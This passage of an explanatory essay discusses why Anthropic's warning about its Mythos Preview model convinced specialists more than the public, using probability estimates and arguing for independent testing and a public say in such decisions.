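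Many people also start from a lower estimate than a specialist would. Someone who gives the warning a 10% chance of being true should raise that to only about 14% on hearing it, using the same chances as before. A successful government test would raise it to 60%. But if they suspect that the government mostly repeats what companies tell it, and would report a success half the time even if the warning was hype, the test would raise their estimate to only 23%. The same test can therefore convince a security specialist but barely change a distrustful voter's mind. More technical detail from Anthropic would not change this. Separate tests and reports from several bodies that people already trust for different reasons, such as a consumer group, a university and a foreign government, would help more.

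A company can also ask the public to take a small step that is worthwhile even if its warning is wrong, such as installing software updates promptly. Anthropic's April post did recommend faster updates, but it addressed that advice to specialists near the end of a long technical document, while the news coverage was about bank chiefs and a model the public could not use.

Part of the public mainly objected to Anthropic making the decision, whether or not its warning was accurate. Schneier on Security points out that Anthropic has a limited staff and budget and is bound to miss things. If it misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the harm will fall on "people who never had a say". Proof that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed would give those people more reason to want a say rather than leave the decision to Anthropic.
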